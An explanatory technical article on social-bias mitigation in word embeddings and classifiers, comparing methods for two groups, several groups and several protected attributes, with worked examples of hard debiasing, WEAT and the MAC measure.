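# Debiasing two groups, several groups and several attributes: how the number of protected groups changes bias-mitigation methods

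## The three cases: two groups, several groups, several attributes

A machine-learning system has social bias when it treats or represents people differently because of their sex, race, religion or a similar characteristic. Such a characteristic is a protected attribute, and the people who share one value of it, such as women or Muslims, form a protected group. Debiasing means reducing this bias by changing the data a system learns from, the training itself, or the finished system and its output. Researchers designed many of the best-known methods for one attribute with two groups, usually men and women. Real populations have more groups and more attributes, and a method that works for two groups does not always work in these other cases. Gandhi, Singh and Hegde (2026) report in *RobustDebias* that debiasing methods for language models still typically deal with one demographic characteristic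 at a time.

### Bias in word vectors and in classifiers

A word embedding gives each word a vector, a list of perhaps 300 numbers, which a program learns from the words that appear near that word in a large body of text. Words with similar meanings get similar vectors, and the differences between vectors often match relations between words. The difference between "woman" and "man" is roughly the difference between "queen" and "king", so arithmetic on the vectors can complete the analogy "man is to king as woman is to what?". Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker*, tested such analogies on vectors trained on Google News articles. When they replaced "king" with "computer programmer", the arithmetic returned "homemaker". They also ranked occupations along the line from "she" to "he". Homemaker, nurse and receptionist were at the "she"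 end, and maestro, skipper and protégé were at the "he" end.

This matters because other programs use the vectors as input. Bolukbasi and colleagues imagine a search engine ranking the web pages of two computer science students, which are identical except for the students' names, John and Mary. The vectors place computing terms closer to male names, so the engine would rank John's page first. Debiasing here means editing the vectors to meet two competing goals. "Nurse" should end up equally far from "he" and "she", but "queen" should stay female and "father" should stay close to "man".

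A classifier assigns a label to a case, for example "approve" or "refuse" to a loan application. The city of Amsterdam built one to decide which welfare applications to investigate, and the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained the code and the results. The model computed a risk score from 15 inputs and sent every application scoring above 0.56 to an investigator. None of the inputs explicitly recorded sex or racial background, but an input that correlates with a protected attribute can stand in for it. The model flagged 53.04% of non-Dutch applicants and 34.58% of Dutch applicants.

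The city then debiased the model by reweighting its training data, which came from past investigations. Among cases that had merited investigation, it gave more weight to applicants with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western nationality. It did the opposite among cases that had not merited investigation. On test data, this nearly closed the gap in wrongful flags between the two groups. But in a live pilot in the summer of 2023, the model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and the city shelved the project that November. Lighthouse Reports attributes the excess wrongful flags in the pilot to a threshold that was probably too low, but has no comparably simple explanation for why the bias reversed.

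### Measuring bias between two groups

Most of the vocabulary for bias in classifiers comes from the two-group case. Let $A$ be the protected attribute, with values 0 and 1 for the two groups. Let $\hat{Y}$ be the classifier's decision and $Y$ the true outcome, where 1 is the favourable value of each. In lending, $\hat{Y} = 1$ means the bank grants the loan, and $Y = 1$ means the applicant would repay it.

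The selection rate of group $a$ is the share of the group that gets the favourable decision, $P(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid A = a)$. Demographic parity holds when the two groups have the same selection rate:

$$P(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid A = 0) = P(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid A = 1)$$

The true-positive rate, $P(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid A = a, Y = 1)$, covers only those members of the group whose true outcome is favourable: of the people who would repay, what share gets a loan? Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, gave the name equal opportunity to the condition that this rate is the same in both groups:

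$$\mathrm{TPR}_0 = \mathrm{TPR}_1$$

where $\mathrm{TPR}_a$ is the true-positive rate of group $a$.

A lender can satisfy demographic parity and still fall far short of equal opportunity. Suppose each group has 100 loan applicants, and 60 in the first group would repay but only 30 in the second. A bank approves 40 good payers from the first group and 40 applicants at random from the second. Both groups have a 40% approval rate, so demographic parity holds. But the bank has approved 40 of the 60 good payers in the first group (67%) and only about 12 of the 30 in the second (40%). Hardt and colleagues point out that this can happen without ill will, when a lender has little training data on one group. They also object that demographic parity rules out a perfect predictor when repayment rates differ between groups. A bank that foresaw every repayment would approve 60 people in one group and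 30 in the other, which satisfies equal opportunity but violates demographic parity.

The argument for demographic parity starts with the concern that $Y$ may be unreliable. *Common fairness metrics*, a guide to the open-source toolkit Fairlearn, recommends considering it where the data are known to contain biases, since a true-positive rate is accurate only if the labels correctly record who deserved the favourable outcome. Amsterdam had this problem because its labels came from earlier caseworkers, who may have been quicker to call a non-Dutch applicant suspicious. Equal opportunity also ignores everyone whose true outcome is unfavourable, so it does not measure unequal rates of mistaken approval.

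In the Amsterdam case, the favourable decision is not to investigate an applicant. Before the reweighting, 46.96% of non-Dutch and 65.42% of Dutch applicants received that decision, a gap in selection rates of about 18 points. Among applicants with nothing to investigate, the figures were 56.12% and 74.14%, so the gap in equal opportunity was also about 18 points. But 39.60% of the Dutch applicants whom the model flagged were flagged wrongly, against 33.33% of the non-Dutch, so the Dutch fared worse on that measure. The choice of measure is therefore contestable even with two groups, although each gap takes only one subtraction to calculate.

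### Two counts behind three names

*'Thy algorithm shalt not bear false witness'* (Schlender and Spanakis, 2020) compares several ways of removing religious bias from word vectors and distinguishes three kinds of debiasing. Binary debiasing reduces unequal treatment between two groups of one attribute. Multi-class debiasing deals with bias across more than two groups; the paper's example is Christianity, Islam and Judaism. Joint debiasing corrects several attributes at once.

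Binary and multi-class debiasing differ in how many groups an attribute has, while joint debiasing covers several attributes at once. Each of those attributes may have two groups or more, so a joint method can also be binary or multi-class, which makes four combinations in total.

Bolukbasi and colleagues worked with one attribute and two groups, and removed a direction along which female and male words differ from word vectors. *Black is to Criminal as Caucasian is to Police* (Manzini, Lim and colleagues, 2019) widened that direction to a subspace to handle race (Black, Caucasian and Asian) and religion (Christian, Jewish and Muslim), but corrected each attribute separately. *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes* (Chen, Sarro and colleagues, 2023) tested 11 existing methods on classifiers with two attributes at once, sex and either race or age, each split into two groups.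 *Joint Multiclass Debiasing of Word Embeddings* (Popović, Lemmerich and Strohmaier, 2020) edited word vectors for gender, race and religion together, guided by a test of how strongly words associate with one another.

| | Two groups per attribute | Three or more groups in at least one attribute |
|---|---|---|
| **One attribute** | Bolukbasi and colleagues: gender, word vectors | Manzini and colleagues: race or religion, word vectors |
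| **Several attributes** | Chen and colleagues: sex with race or age, classifiers | Popović and colleagues: gender, race and religion, word vectors |

The bottom-right cell contains less evidence than it appears to, because Popović and colleagues used three groups only for religion (Islam, Christianity and atheism). They used two for gender, male and female, and two for race, represented by a list of typically Black names and a list of typically white ones.

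The top-left cell still contains the most work. Many of the classifier methods that *FairSplit* (2026) compares with its own accept only two groups by design, and *FairSelect* (2026) finds that researchers evaluate most approaches on one demographic attribute at a time. Researchers also move problems into the left-hand column by merging groups. Chen and colleagues use white and non-white, as does *MIFair* (Monnier, George and colleagues, 2026) in its tests on income data, even though its method accepts any number of groups.

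Merging groups can hide much of the disparity between them. New York City's *Bias Audit* rule for automated hiring tools gives an example with seven race and ethnicity categories, in which the tool selects 51.7% of white applicants and 43.6% of Black applicants, a gap of 8.1 points. If all the categories other than white are pooled, their combined selection rate is 47.1%, and the gap shrinks to 4.6 points. *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (2025) reports a similar comparison for predictions of reoffending. Correcting only for the difference between Caucasian and non-Caucasian defendants did not bring the finer groups' predicted rates into line, but correcting for all the protected attributes did.

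### "Multi-class" elsewhere

In most of machine learning, a multi-class classifier is one that chooses among three or more labels, regardless of the number of protected groups. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) illustrates the difference between multi-class and multi-group problems with a bank that offers a micro-loan, standard credit or a premium line to applicants from three demographic groups. The three products make the problem multi-class, and the three groups make it multi-group.

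Fairness measures must be extended separately for more than two labels, because there may no longer be a single favourable decision. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026) requires each label to be assigned at the same rate in every group. With two labels, this is ordinary demographic parity, because each group's two rates add up to one, so equalising one across groups also equalises the other.

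Debiasing papers also use "multi-class" in different senses. Schlender and Spanakis call religion a "class" and Islam a "subclass", so in their own terms, their multi-class debiasing concerns one class with several subclasses. In Monnier and colleagues' test of "multiclass" fairness, the classes are blond, brown and black hair, which the model predicts from a photograph, and each protected attribute has two groups.

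### How many groups there are to compare

With several attributes, someone has to decide which groups to compare. Chen and colleagues give an example with four groups: white men, non-white men, white women and non-white women, with selection rates of 50%, 40%, 30% and 20%. The widest gap is 30 points. If the four groups are equally large, comparing men with women shows a gap of only 20 points, and comparing white with non-white people shows only 10.

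*Fairness with Overlapping Groups* (Yang, Cisse and Koyejo, 2020) sets out the options for $M$ attributes, where attribute $i$ has $k_i$ groups. An auditor who checks each attribute separately must check $k_1 + k_2 + \dots + k_M$ groups, and each person belongs to one group per attribute. An auditor who checks full intersections, which fix a value on every attribute, must check $k_1 \times k_2 \times \dots \times k_M$ groups, and each person belongs to exactly one.

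A more exhaustive option includes every combination of any of the attributes, such as women, Muslims, Black women and Black Muslim women. For $M$ attributes with two groups each, Yang and colleagues count $3^M$ combinations, because each attribute offers three choices: the first group, the second group, or no restriction. One combination is the whole population, with no attribute restricted, so $3^M - 1$ proper groups remain. More generally, an attribute with $k$ groups offers $k + 1$ choices.

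If sex has 2 groups, race has 5 and religion has 4, checking each attribute separately involves 2 + 5 + 4 = 11 groups. There are 2 × 5 × 4 = 40 full intersections, which fix all three attributes. Counting every combination of one, two or three attributes gives 3 × 6 × 5 − 1 = 89 groups. These are the 11 single-attribute groups, the 40 full intersections and 38 groups that fix two attributes (10 for sex and race, 8 for sex and religion, and 20 for race and religion).

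| Groups compared | General count | Sex (2), race (5), religion (4) | $M$ attributes with two groups each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each attribute separately | $k_1 + k_2 + \dots + k_M$ | 11 | $2M$ |
| Full intersections | $k_1 \times k_2 \times \dots \times k_M$ | 40 | $2^M$ |
| All partial and full combinations | $(k_1 + 1)(k_2 + 1) \cdots (k_M + 1) - 1$ | 89 | $3^M - 1$ |

The sum grows much more slowly than the other two counts as attributes are added. Ten attributes with two groups each give 20 groups for separate checks, 1,024 full intersections and 59,048 combinations of all kinds. The number of comparisons grows even faster if an auditor compares every group with every other, a practice that Monnier and colleagues criticise for scaling poorly. The 40 intersections in the example form 780 pairs.

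New York City's hiring rule is a manageable example of the exhaustive option. It requires auditors to report on 23 groups: 2 sexes, 7 race and ethnicity categories, and their 14 intersections. In the city's worked example, the selection rates for men and women are almost equal, at 48% and 47%. The rates for the intersections range from 52.2% for white men to 41.2% for Native American women, but the latter figure is based on only 17 applicants, 7 of whom were selected.

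## Two groups: removing one direction from word vectors

The method of Bolukbasi and colleagues edits word vectors after training and removes the gender direction only from words that should be neutral. Schlender and Spanakis trace several later debiasing methods back to it.

### Finding the bias direction

The method first scales every vector to length 1. The similarity of two words is then the dot product of their vectors, which equals the cosine of the angle between them. The similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.

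The bias direction comes from ten defining pairs, whose words differ mainly in gender: she/he, her/his, woman/man, Mary/John, herself/himself, daughter/son, mother/father, gal/guy, girl/boy and female/male. The method uses several pairs because the difference between the two word vectors varies from pair to pair. "She" minus "he" gives a different vector from "woman" minus "man", partly because "man" is also a verb and an exclamation. Bolukbasi and colleagues tested each pair on 100 words that crowd workers had listed as female or male by definition, by checking which word of the pair each one was closer to. This sorted 92% of the words correctly with she/he, but only 75% with Mary/John.

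To combine the pairs, the method measures how far each word lies from the midpoint of its pair. For a female word $x_i$ and a male word $y_i$, the two offsets are $h_i$ and $-h_i$, where $h_i = (x_i - y_i)/2$, as Vargas and Cotterell (2020) show in *Exploring the Linear Subspace Hypothesis in Gender Bias Mitigation*. Principal component analysis then finds the unit vector along which the offsets are largest overall:

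$$g = \arg\max_{\|v\| = 1} \sum_{i=1}^{10} (h_i \cdot v)^2$$

This first principal component, $g$, is the bias direction. In the Google News vectors, it accounted for most of the variation among the ten differences. If $g$ points towards the female words, a positive $w \cdot g$ means the word $w$ leans female, and a negative value means it leans male. Across 327 occupation names, the average absolute value of this score was 0.08.

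### Neutralise and equalise

The method needs a list of words to leave gendered. Bolukbasi and colleagues used dictionary definitions to pick 218, then trained a classifier on them to find more among the 3 million words and phrases in the Google News vectors. This gave 6,449 gendered words, and they treated the rest as neutral. The classifier had an F-score of about 0.63, where 1 means finding every gendered word and flagging no others, so the list misses some gendered words and includes some neutral ones.

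Neutralising subtracts the part of a neutral word's vector that lies along $g$ and scales the result back to length 1:

$$w' = \frac{w - (w \cdot g)\,g}{\|w - (w \cdot g)\,g\|}$$

Equalising then adjusts pairs such as grandmother and grandfather, so that the two words differ only in gender. Let $\mu$ be the mean of the two vectors and $\nu = \mu - (\mu \cdot g)\,g$ the part of that mean without gender. For two words and one direction, the formula reduces to:

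$$x' = \nu + \sqrt{1 - \|\nu\|^2}\; g, \qquad y' = \nu - \sqrt{1 - \|\nu\|^2}\; g$$

Both words get the same non-gender part, plus gender parts of equal size and opposite sign. The square root makes each vector's length 1.

An example with invented vectors in three dimensions shows why the method needs both steps. Take two defining pairs:

- she = (0.8, 0.6, 0) and he = (−0.6, 0.8, 0), so $h_1$ = (0.7, −0.1, 0)
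- woman = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and man = (−0.8, 0.6, 0), so $h_2$ = (0.7, 0.1, 0)

The two offsets disagree slightly in the second coordinate, and the disagreements cancel. The first principal component is $g$ = (1, 0, 0), which accounts for 0.98 of the total squared length of 1.00. Now take "babysit", which should be neutral, and the pair grandmother and grandfather:

| | Start | After neutralising | After equalising |
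|---|---|---|---|
| babysit | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |
| grandmother | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | (0.6, 0, 0.8) |
| grandfather | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | (−0.6, 0, 0.8) |
| Similarity of babysit to grandmother | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Similarity of babysit to grandfather | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

Before debiasing, "babysit" is closer to "grandmother". Neutralising alone leaves it closer to "grandfather", because the two words differ in the third coordinate and are not equally far from the centre along $g$. Equalising the pair as well removes both differences, so "babysit" becomes equally similar to both words. The mean of the pair is (0.4, 0, 0.8), so $\nu$ = (0, 0, 0.8) and $\sqrt{1 - \|\nu\|^2}$ = 0.6.

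Every neutralised word is equally similar to both words of every equalised pair, because the neutralised word has no component along $g$ and the two words of the pair differ only along $g$.

Equalising can also remove distinctions that a language model might need. For example, English speakers "grandfather" a regulation when they exempt existing cases from it, but they don't use "grandmother" this way.

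### The soft version

The soft version trades some bias removal for less distortion. It looks for a matrix $T$ that transforms all the word vectors at once and minimises

$$\|(TW)^\top (TW) - W^\top W\|_F^2 + \lambda\, \|(TN)^\top (Tg)\|_F^2$$

The columns of $W$ are all the word vectors, the columns of $N$ are the neutral ones, and $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix. The first term penalises any change in the similarities between words. The second penalises any gender component left in the neutral words, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. A very large $\lambda$ has the same effect on neutral words as neutralising them. Bolukbasi and colleagues used $\lambda = 0.2$.

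To test both versions, they generated 150 she/he analogies from the vectors and asked ten crowd workers to rate each one. A majority saw a gender stereotype in 19% of the analogies before debiasing and in 6% after hard debiasing, which combines neutralising and equalising. "He is to doctor as she is to nurse" became "he is to doctor as she is to physician". The soft version removed fewer stereotypes. The hard-debiased vectors scored 57.0 on a standard analogy test, the same as the original vectors, so the edit had not noticeably damaged them.

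### The Word Embedding Association Test

Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) proposed the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which measures bias without needing a bias direction, in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*. WEAT adapts a psychological test in which people sort words into categories, and faster responses suggest a stronger mental association. It replaces response times with the similarity between word vectors.

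The test takes two sets of group words, $X$ and $Y$, and two sets of attribute words, $A$ and $B$. For example, $X$ could be eight male names, $Y$ eight female names, $A$ career words such as "salary" and $B$ family words such as "wedding". The association of a single name $w$ is its average similarity to the career words minus its average similarity to the family words:

$$s(w, A, B) = \operatorname{mean}_{a \in A} \cos(w, a) - \operatorname{mean}_{b \in B} \cos(w, b)$$

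The effect size compares the two sets of names:

$$d = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x \in X} s(x, A, B) - \operatorname{mean}_{y \in Y} s(y, A, B)}{\operatorname{std}_{w \in X \cup Y}\, s(w, A, B)}$$

A positive $d$ means that the male names lean more towards career, relative to family, than the female names do. The maximum value of $d$ is 2. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues found an effect size of 1.81 for this test on vectors trained on web text. The p-value is the share of all 12,870 possible splits of the 16 names into two sets of eight that produce a larger difference than the real split.

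Suppose two male names have associations of 0.3 and 0.1, and two female names have −0.1 and −0.3. The means differ by 0.4 and the standard deviation of all four associations is about 0.22, so $d$ is about 1.8. If all four associations were ten times smaller, $d$ would be the same. A large effect size therefore shows that the groups are well separated relative to the spread of the associations, but the associations may be weak. *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (2019) also proves that someone who chooses the attribute words carefully can make almost any word look gender-biased relative to another.

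A low effect size does not guarantee that word vectors are unbiased either. *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings* (2021) gives an example in which "secretary" and "engineer" are equally associated with one gender, so the difference between them is zero and WEAT detects no bias. *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (2024) concludes that the test can confirm a stereotype but cannot prove that there is none.

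WEAT consists of two subtractions, one between two attribute sets and one between two groups, so it cannot compare three sets at once. With Christian, Jewish and Muslim words, an analyst would have to run it on each of the three pairs and then decide how to combine the results.

### What exactly two groups make easy

Both the debiasing method and the test rely on there being two groups. Two points always lie on a line, so one direction can capture the difference between the words of a pair, with each end corresponding to one group. A single signed number then gives both the size of a word's bias and the group it leans towards. Manzini and colleagues note that with more groups, their method can measure the size of a word's bias component but not which group's extreme the word is near.

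Equalising is also simple because two words' offsets from their midpoint are always equal and opposite. With three words and one direction, the same formula would fail because it would give each word an offset of the same size along either $+g$ or $-g$, so at least two of the three would end up with identical vectors. Finally, two groups have only one gap to close, so closing it cannot widen another.

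### Words with similar bias still cluster

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested whether the hard-debiased vectors still contained bias. They took the 500 most female-leaning and 500 most male-leaning words according to the original vectors, leaving out words that are gendered by definition. They then used k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to split the 1,000 debiased vectors into two groups without using the original leanings. The clusters matched those leanings with 92.5% accuracy, compared with 99.9% before debiasing and about 50% for a random split.

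A classifier could recover the leanings too. Gonen and Goldberg trained one on 1,000 strongly biased words and tested it on 4,000 others. It classified 88.88% of them correctly, compared with 98.25% before debiasing. They also counted the male-leaning words among each profession's nearest neighbours. The correlation between this count and the profession's original bias fell only from 0.747 to 0.606. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver".

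The arithmetic of projection partly explains this. Before rescaling, removing $g$ from two words $w$ and $v$ changes their similarity by $(w \cdot g)(v \cdot g)$. If both words have the average occupation score of 0.08, the change is only 0.0064. Words that were neighbours because they appear in similar contexts therefore remain neighbours, even if gender stereotypes partly shaped those contexts.

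Bolukbasi and colleagues had already described such indirect bias. "Receptionist" was closer to "softball" than to "football", and they calculated that gender accounted for 67% of its similarity to "softball". Hard debiasing moved "receptionist" down the list of occupations nearest to "softball", but they had no general measure of how much indirect bias remained.

### What this means for defining bias as a projection

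If bias is defined as the projection on $g$, deleting that projection will always reduce the measured bias to zero, whatever else the vectors contain. The same is true if bias is defined by several directions and all of them are deleted. Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the gender direction is a way to measure a word's gender association but does not determine it. They argue that the practical danger lies in the associations that remain after the deletion. A program that screens résumés could learn to prefer words typical of men's résumés without using "he" or "she".

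*Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* gives a theoretical defence of projection, proving that under certain conditions it is equivalent to training the vectors on text that is unbiased with respect to the words defining the bias subspace. But this guarantee covers a word's relation to those defining words, so it does not answer Gonen and Goldberg's objection, which is about the relations among all the other words.

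Other researchers asked whether the method had simply found the wrong direction. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Double-Hard Debias*, showed that word frequency distorts it. When they duplicated some of the sentences containing "boy" and retrained the vectors, the length of the boy–girl difference changed by 5.8%, while that of man–woman changed by 1.8%. Their method first removes a direction associated with frequency and then applies hard debiasing. They report these results for word2vec vectors, the type that Bolukbasi and colleagues used:

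| Test | Original | Hard debiasing | Double-Hard Debias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering accuracy, 500 most biased words of each gender | 99.3% | 74.3% | 52.3% |
| WEAT effect size, career and family | 1.89 | 1.80 | 1.73 |
| WEAT effect size, mathematics and arts | 1.82 | 1.57 | 1.51 |
| WEAT effect size, science and arts | 1.57 | 0.83 | 0.68 |

Wang and colleagues tried candidate directions and removed the one that gave the lowest clustering accuracy. Their clustering result, which is almost at chance, partly reflects that selection, so it is a weaker answer to Gonen and Goldberg than it appears. The effect size for career and family, which was not used in the selection, hardly changed.

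Vargas and Cotterell tested whether gender bias follows a curved surface rather than a straight direction. Their non-linear version of the method did no better than the linear one, either on WEAT or in removing indirect bias. The bias could also be linear but occupy many directions. *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026) describes a later argument that gender information is spread over hundreds of directions, which led to methods that apply the projection repeatedly.

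Researchers still use projection on language models. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) subtracts a bias direction from a model's internal states while the model runs. In *Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads*, Jahan (2026) removes four directions from the output of selected components.

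## Three or more groups: from one direction to a subspace

Manzini and colleagues extended hard debiasing to attributes with three or more groups. They kept the neutralising and equalising steps but replaced the single bias direction with a bias subspace, which can contain several directions.

### Defining sets with one word per group

Instead of defining pairs, the method uses defining sets, which contain one word for each group. For religion, Manzini and colleagues used five sets, one in each column:

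| Group | Religion | Believer | Building | Scripture | Clergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jewish | judaism | jew | synagogue | torah | rabbi |
| Christian | christianity | christian | church | bible | priest |
| Muslim | islam | muslim | mosque | quran | imam |

Ideally, the words in a set differ only in religion. The method averages the three vectors in each set and subtracts this mean from each of them. This removes what the words have in common, such as that synagogues, churches and mosques are all places of worship, and leaves three offsets. Principal component analysis of all 15 offsets then finds the $k$ perpendicular directions $b_1, \dots, b_k$ along which they vary most. These directions span the bias subspace $B$. With two groups and $k = 1$, this is the same procedure as that of Bolukbasi and colleagues.

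Neutralising a word $w$ now means removing its components along all $k$ directions:

$$w_B = \sum_{i=1}^{k} (w \cdot b_i)\, b_i, \qquad w' = \frac{w - w_B}{\|w - w_B\|}$$

Equalising works on one set at a time. Let $\mu$ be the mean of the set, $\mu_B$ the part of the mean inside the subspace and $\nu = \mu - \mu_B$ the part outside it. Each word $x$ in the set becomes

$$x' = \nu + \sqrt{1 - \|\nu\|^2}\; \frac{x_B - \mu_B}{\|x_B - \mu_B\|}$$

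All the words in the set now have the same component outside the subspace. Inside it, each word's offset keeps its direction, but all the offsets have the same length.

A neutralised word has no component inside the subspace, so it has the same similarity, $w' \cdot \nu$, to every word in an equalised set. "Violent" is therefore equally close to "mosque", "church" and "synagogue". This works for any number of groups, but only for words in the equalised sets.

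### Why K groups need at most K − 1 directions

Two points always lie on a line and three on a plane. In general, $K$ points lie in a flat space of at most $K - 1$ dimensions, because their offsets from their mean add up to zero and the last offset therefore follows from the others. *Linear and Quadratic Discriminant Analysis*, a guide from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, notes this limit for the means of $K$ classes. *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings* makes the same point using differences between groups. Subtracting the Christian–Muslim difference from the Christian–Jewish difference gives the Muslim–Jewish difference, so the third comparison adds no new direction.

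This limit applies to a single defining set, or to one average vector per group. If the differences between religions were the same in every set, two directions would fully capture them. In practice, the differences vary somewhat from set to set. Each set of three words can contribute two directions, so the five religion sets can span up to ten.

An example with invented vectors shows what happens when $k$ is too small. Take church = (0.6, 0, 0.8), synagogue = (−0.6, 0, 0.8) and mosque = (0, 0.6, 0.8), whose mean is (0, 0.2, 0.8). The offsets are (0.6, −0.2, 0), (−0.6, −0.2, 0) and (0, 0.4, 0). The first principal component is (1, 0, 0), which accounts for 75% of the total squared length of the offsets, and the second is (0, 1, 0), which accounts for the rest. Let "violent" be (0, 0.8, 0.6):

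| Similarity of "violent" to | Start | Neutralised with $k = 1$ | Neutralised with $k = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| church | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| synagogue | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| mosque | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.80 |

The first component separates "church" from "synagogue", but "mosque" has no offset along it. Removing that component eliminates three quarters of the variation but leaves the association between "violent" and "mosque" unchanged.

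Equalising with $k = 1$ would only hide this problem. "Violent" would be equally close to all three words, but "mosque" would have the same vector as "church" or "synagogue", because equalised words can take only two positions along one direction. (In this example the formula would divide by zero, but real offsets are rarely exactly zero.) A word outside the defining sets, such as "hijab", could still be close to "violent" along the second direction.

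### Choosing the number of directions

Manzini and colleagues suggest choosing $k$ by checking how much variation each component accounts for, or by setting a threshold. Their code repository, *Debiasing Multiclass Word Embeddings*, uses one component by default, and its example command for religion sets two. WEFE, an open-source library for measuring and reducing bias in word embeddings, uses ten by default.

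Ten components are enough to remove every difference among the words in the five religion sets, including differences found in only one set, such as those between the jobs of a rabbi and an imam. Ten are too many for race, because the five race sets of Manzini and colleagues reuse words and contain only nine different ones, so their offsets span at most seven directions. The other three components would not correspond to any difference between the words, so removing them would delete unrelated information. By default, WEFE also neutralises every word outside the defining sets, so "Ramadan" and "bishop" lose part of their religious meaning unless the user lists them as exceptions.

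A principal component can account for much of the variance without separating the groups. *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings* constructs a case in which words for the same group differ more from one another than the two groups' averages do. Principal component analysis then gives a direction that does not separate those averages at all. The paper exempts hard debiasing from this criticism because of the equalising step, but equalising changes only the listed words.

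### What becomes harder with more groups

The length of $w_B$ shows how large a word's bias component is, but not which group the word leans towards. An analyst can identify the group by scoring the word against each group separately, for example along the offset of "muslim" from the mean of "jew", "christian" and "muslim", but then has three scores to interpret instead of one.

The method also needs matching words for every group. English has many gender pairs, but the five race sets that Manzini and colleagues used are less natural:

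| Group | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 | Set 4 | Set 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | black | african | black | africa | africa |
| White | caucasian | caucasian | white | america | europe |
| Asian | asian | asian | asian | asia | asia |

"America" represents white people in one set and "europe" represents them in another, while "black" and "white" are also colours. Some groups have no equivalent word. For example, atheists, one of the three religious groups that Popović and colleagues used, have no counterpart to a church or a Bible. The method allows sets of different sizes, so a set can leave a group out, but that set then provides no information about the group.

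Manzini and colleagues also warn that their word lists, which they based on data from the United States, may not suit other countries or cultures.

### The Reddit experiment

To test the method, Manzini and colleagues trained five sets of word vectors on the same text, about 56 million sentences that US users had posted on Reddit. They kept only the analogies that appeared in all five sets, so that the examples did not depend on one training run. These included "black is to homeless as caucasian is to servicemen" and "jew is to greedy as muslim is to powerless".

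WEAT compares only two groups at a time, so they introduced a measure for several groups, mean average cosine similarity (MAC). It takes a set $T$ of group words and several sets of stereotype words, $A_1, \dots, A_N$. For religion, $T$ contains the 15 words from the defining sets, and there are three stereotype sets:

- **Jews:** greedy, cheap, hairy, liberal
- **Christians:** judgemental, conservative, familial
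- **Muslims:** violent, terrorist, dirty, uneducated

Despite its name, MAC is an average of cosine distances, where a distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity:

$$\mathrm{MAC} = \frac{1}{|T|\,N} \sum_{t \in T} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \operatorname{mean}_{a \in A_j} \big(1 - \cos(t, a)\big)$$

Unrelated words should have a similarity of about 0 and therefore a distance of about 1, so Manzini and colleagues treat a MAC of 1 as unbiased. They report these scores:

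| Attribute | Before debiasing | Hard debiasing | Soft debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.623 | 0.700 | 0.747 |
| Race | 0.892 | 0.925 | 0.985 |
| Religion | 0.859 | 0.934 | 0.894 |

All six debiased scores are closer to 1 than the originals, and each change is statistically significant at the 5% level. For gender and race, soft debiasing raised MAC more than hard debiasing, although soft debiasing is designed to remove only part of the bias component.

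Manzini and colleagues then checked whether the edited vectors were still useful for labelling parts of speech, finding names and dividing sentences into phrases. When they put the hard-debiased vectors into an already trained part-of-speech tagger, its F-score of about 0.97 fell by 0.010 for gender, 0.012 for race and 0.035 for religion. Retraining the tagger on the new vectors did not recover the loss. They call such changes minor and doubt that many of them are statistically significant, but the loss for religion was more than three times the loss for gender.

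The other two tasks appear to improve, but the figures for religion cannot all be right. The F-score for finding names starts at 0.9971 and reportedly rises by 0.0103, which would take it above the maximum of 1.

They also repeated Gonen and Goldberg's test of whether words with similar bias still cluster. For each profession, they counted how many of its 100 nearest neighbours leaned towards a religious group and correlated this count with the profession's original bias towards that group:

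| Directions removed | jew | christian | muslim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.767 | 0.925 | 0.858 |
| 1 | 0.795 | 0.835 | 0.774 |
| 2 | 0.718 | 0.825 | 0.715 |
| 3 | 0.736 | 0.832 | 0.712 |

Removing one direction made the clustering slightly worse for "jew". Removing two directions ($K - 1$ for three groups) gave lower correlations in all three columns than removing one. Removing a third made little further difference. But even the lowest correlations are above 0.7, so most of the clustering remains.

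### Why a perfect MAC score can hide bias

MAC averages over all the groups, so opposite biases can cancel. Suppose three groups' words have similarities of +0.3, 0 and −0.3 to "violent". The distances are 0.7, 1 and 1.3, and their mean is 1, the MAC score for no bias, even though "violent" is much closer to the first group than to the third.

MAC can also indicate bias when the groups are treated alike. If all three similarities were 0.3, MAC would be 0.7. In the earlier example with "church", "synagogue" and "mosque", neutralising with two directions made "violent" equally similar to all three words, but MAC fell from 0.36 to 0.20, which would count as more bias.

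The formula explains why. For vectors of length 1, it simplifies to

$$\mathrm{MAC} = 1 - \bar{t} \cdot \bar{a}$$

where $\bar{t}$ is the mean of all the group words and $\bar{a}$ is the mean of the stereotype sets' averages. The offsets of "church", "synagogue" and "mosque" from their mean add up to zero, so they have no effect on $\bar{t}$. Yet the debiasing method uses exactly these offsets to find the bias subspace. A change in MAC therefore shows that the group words as a whole have moved closer to the stereotype words or further from them, but not whether the differences between groups have shrunk.

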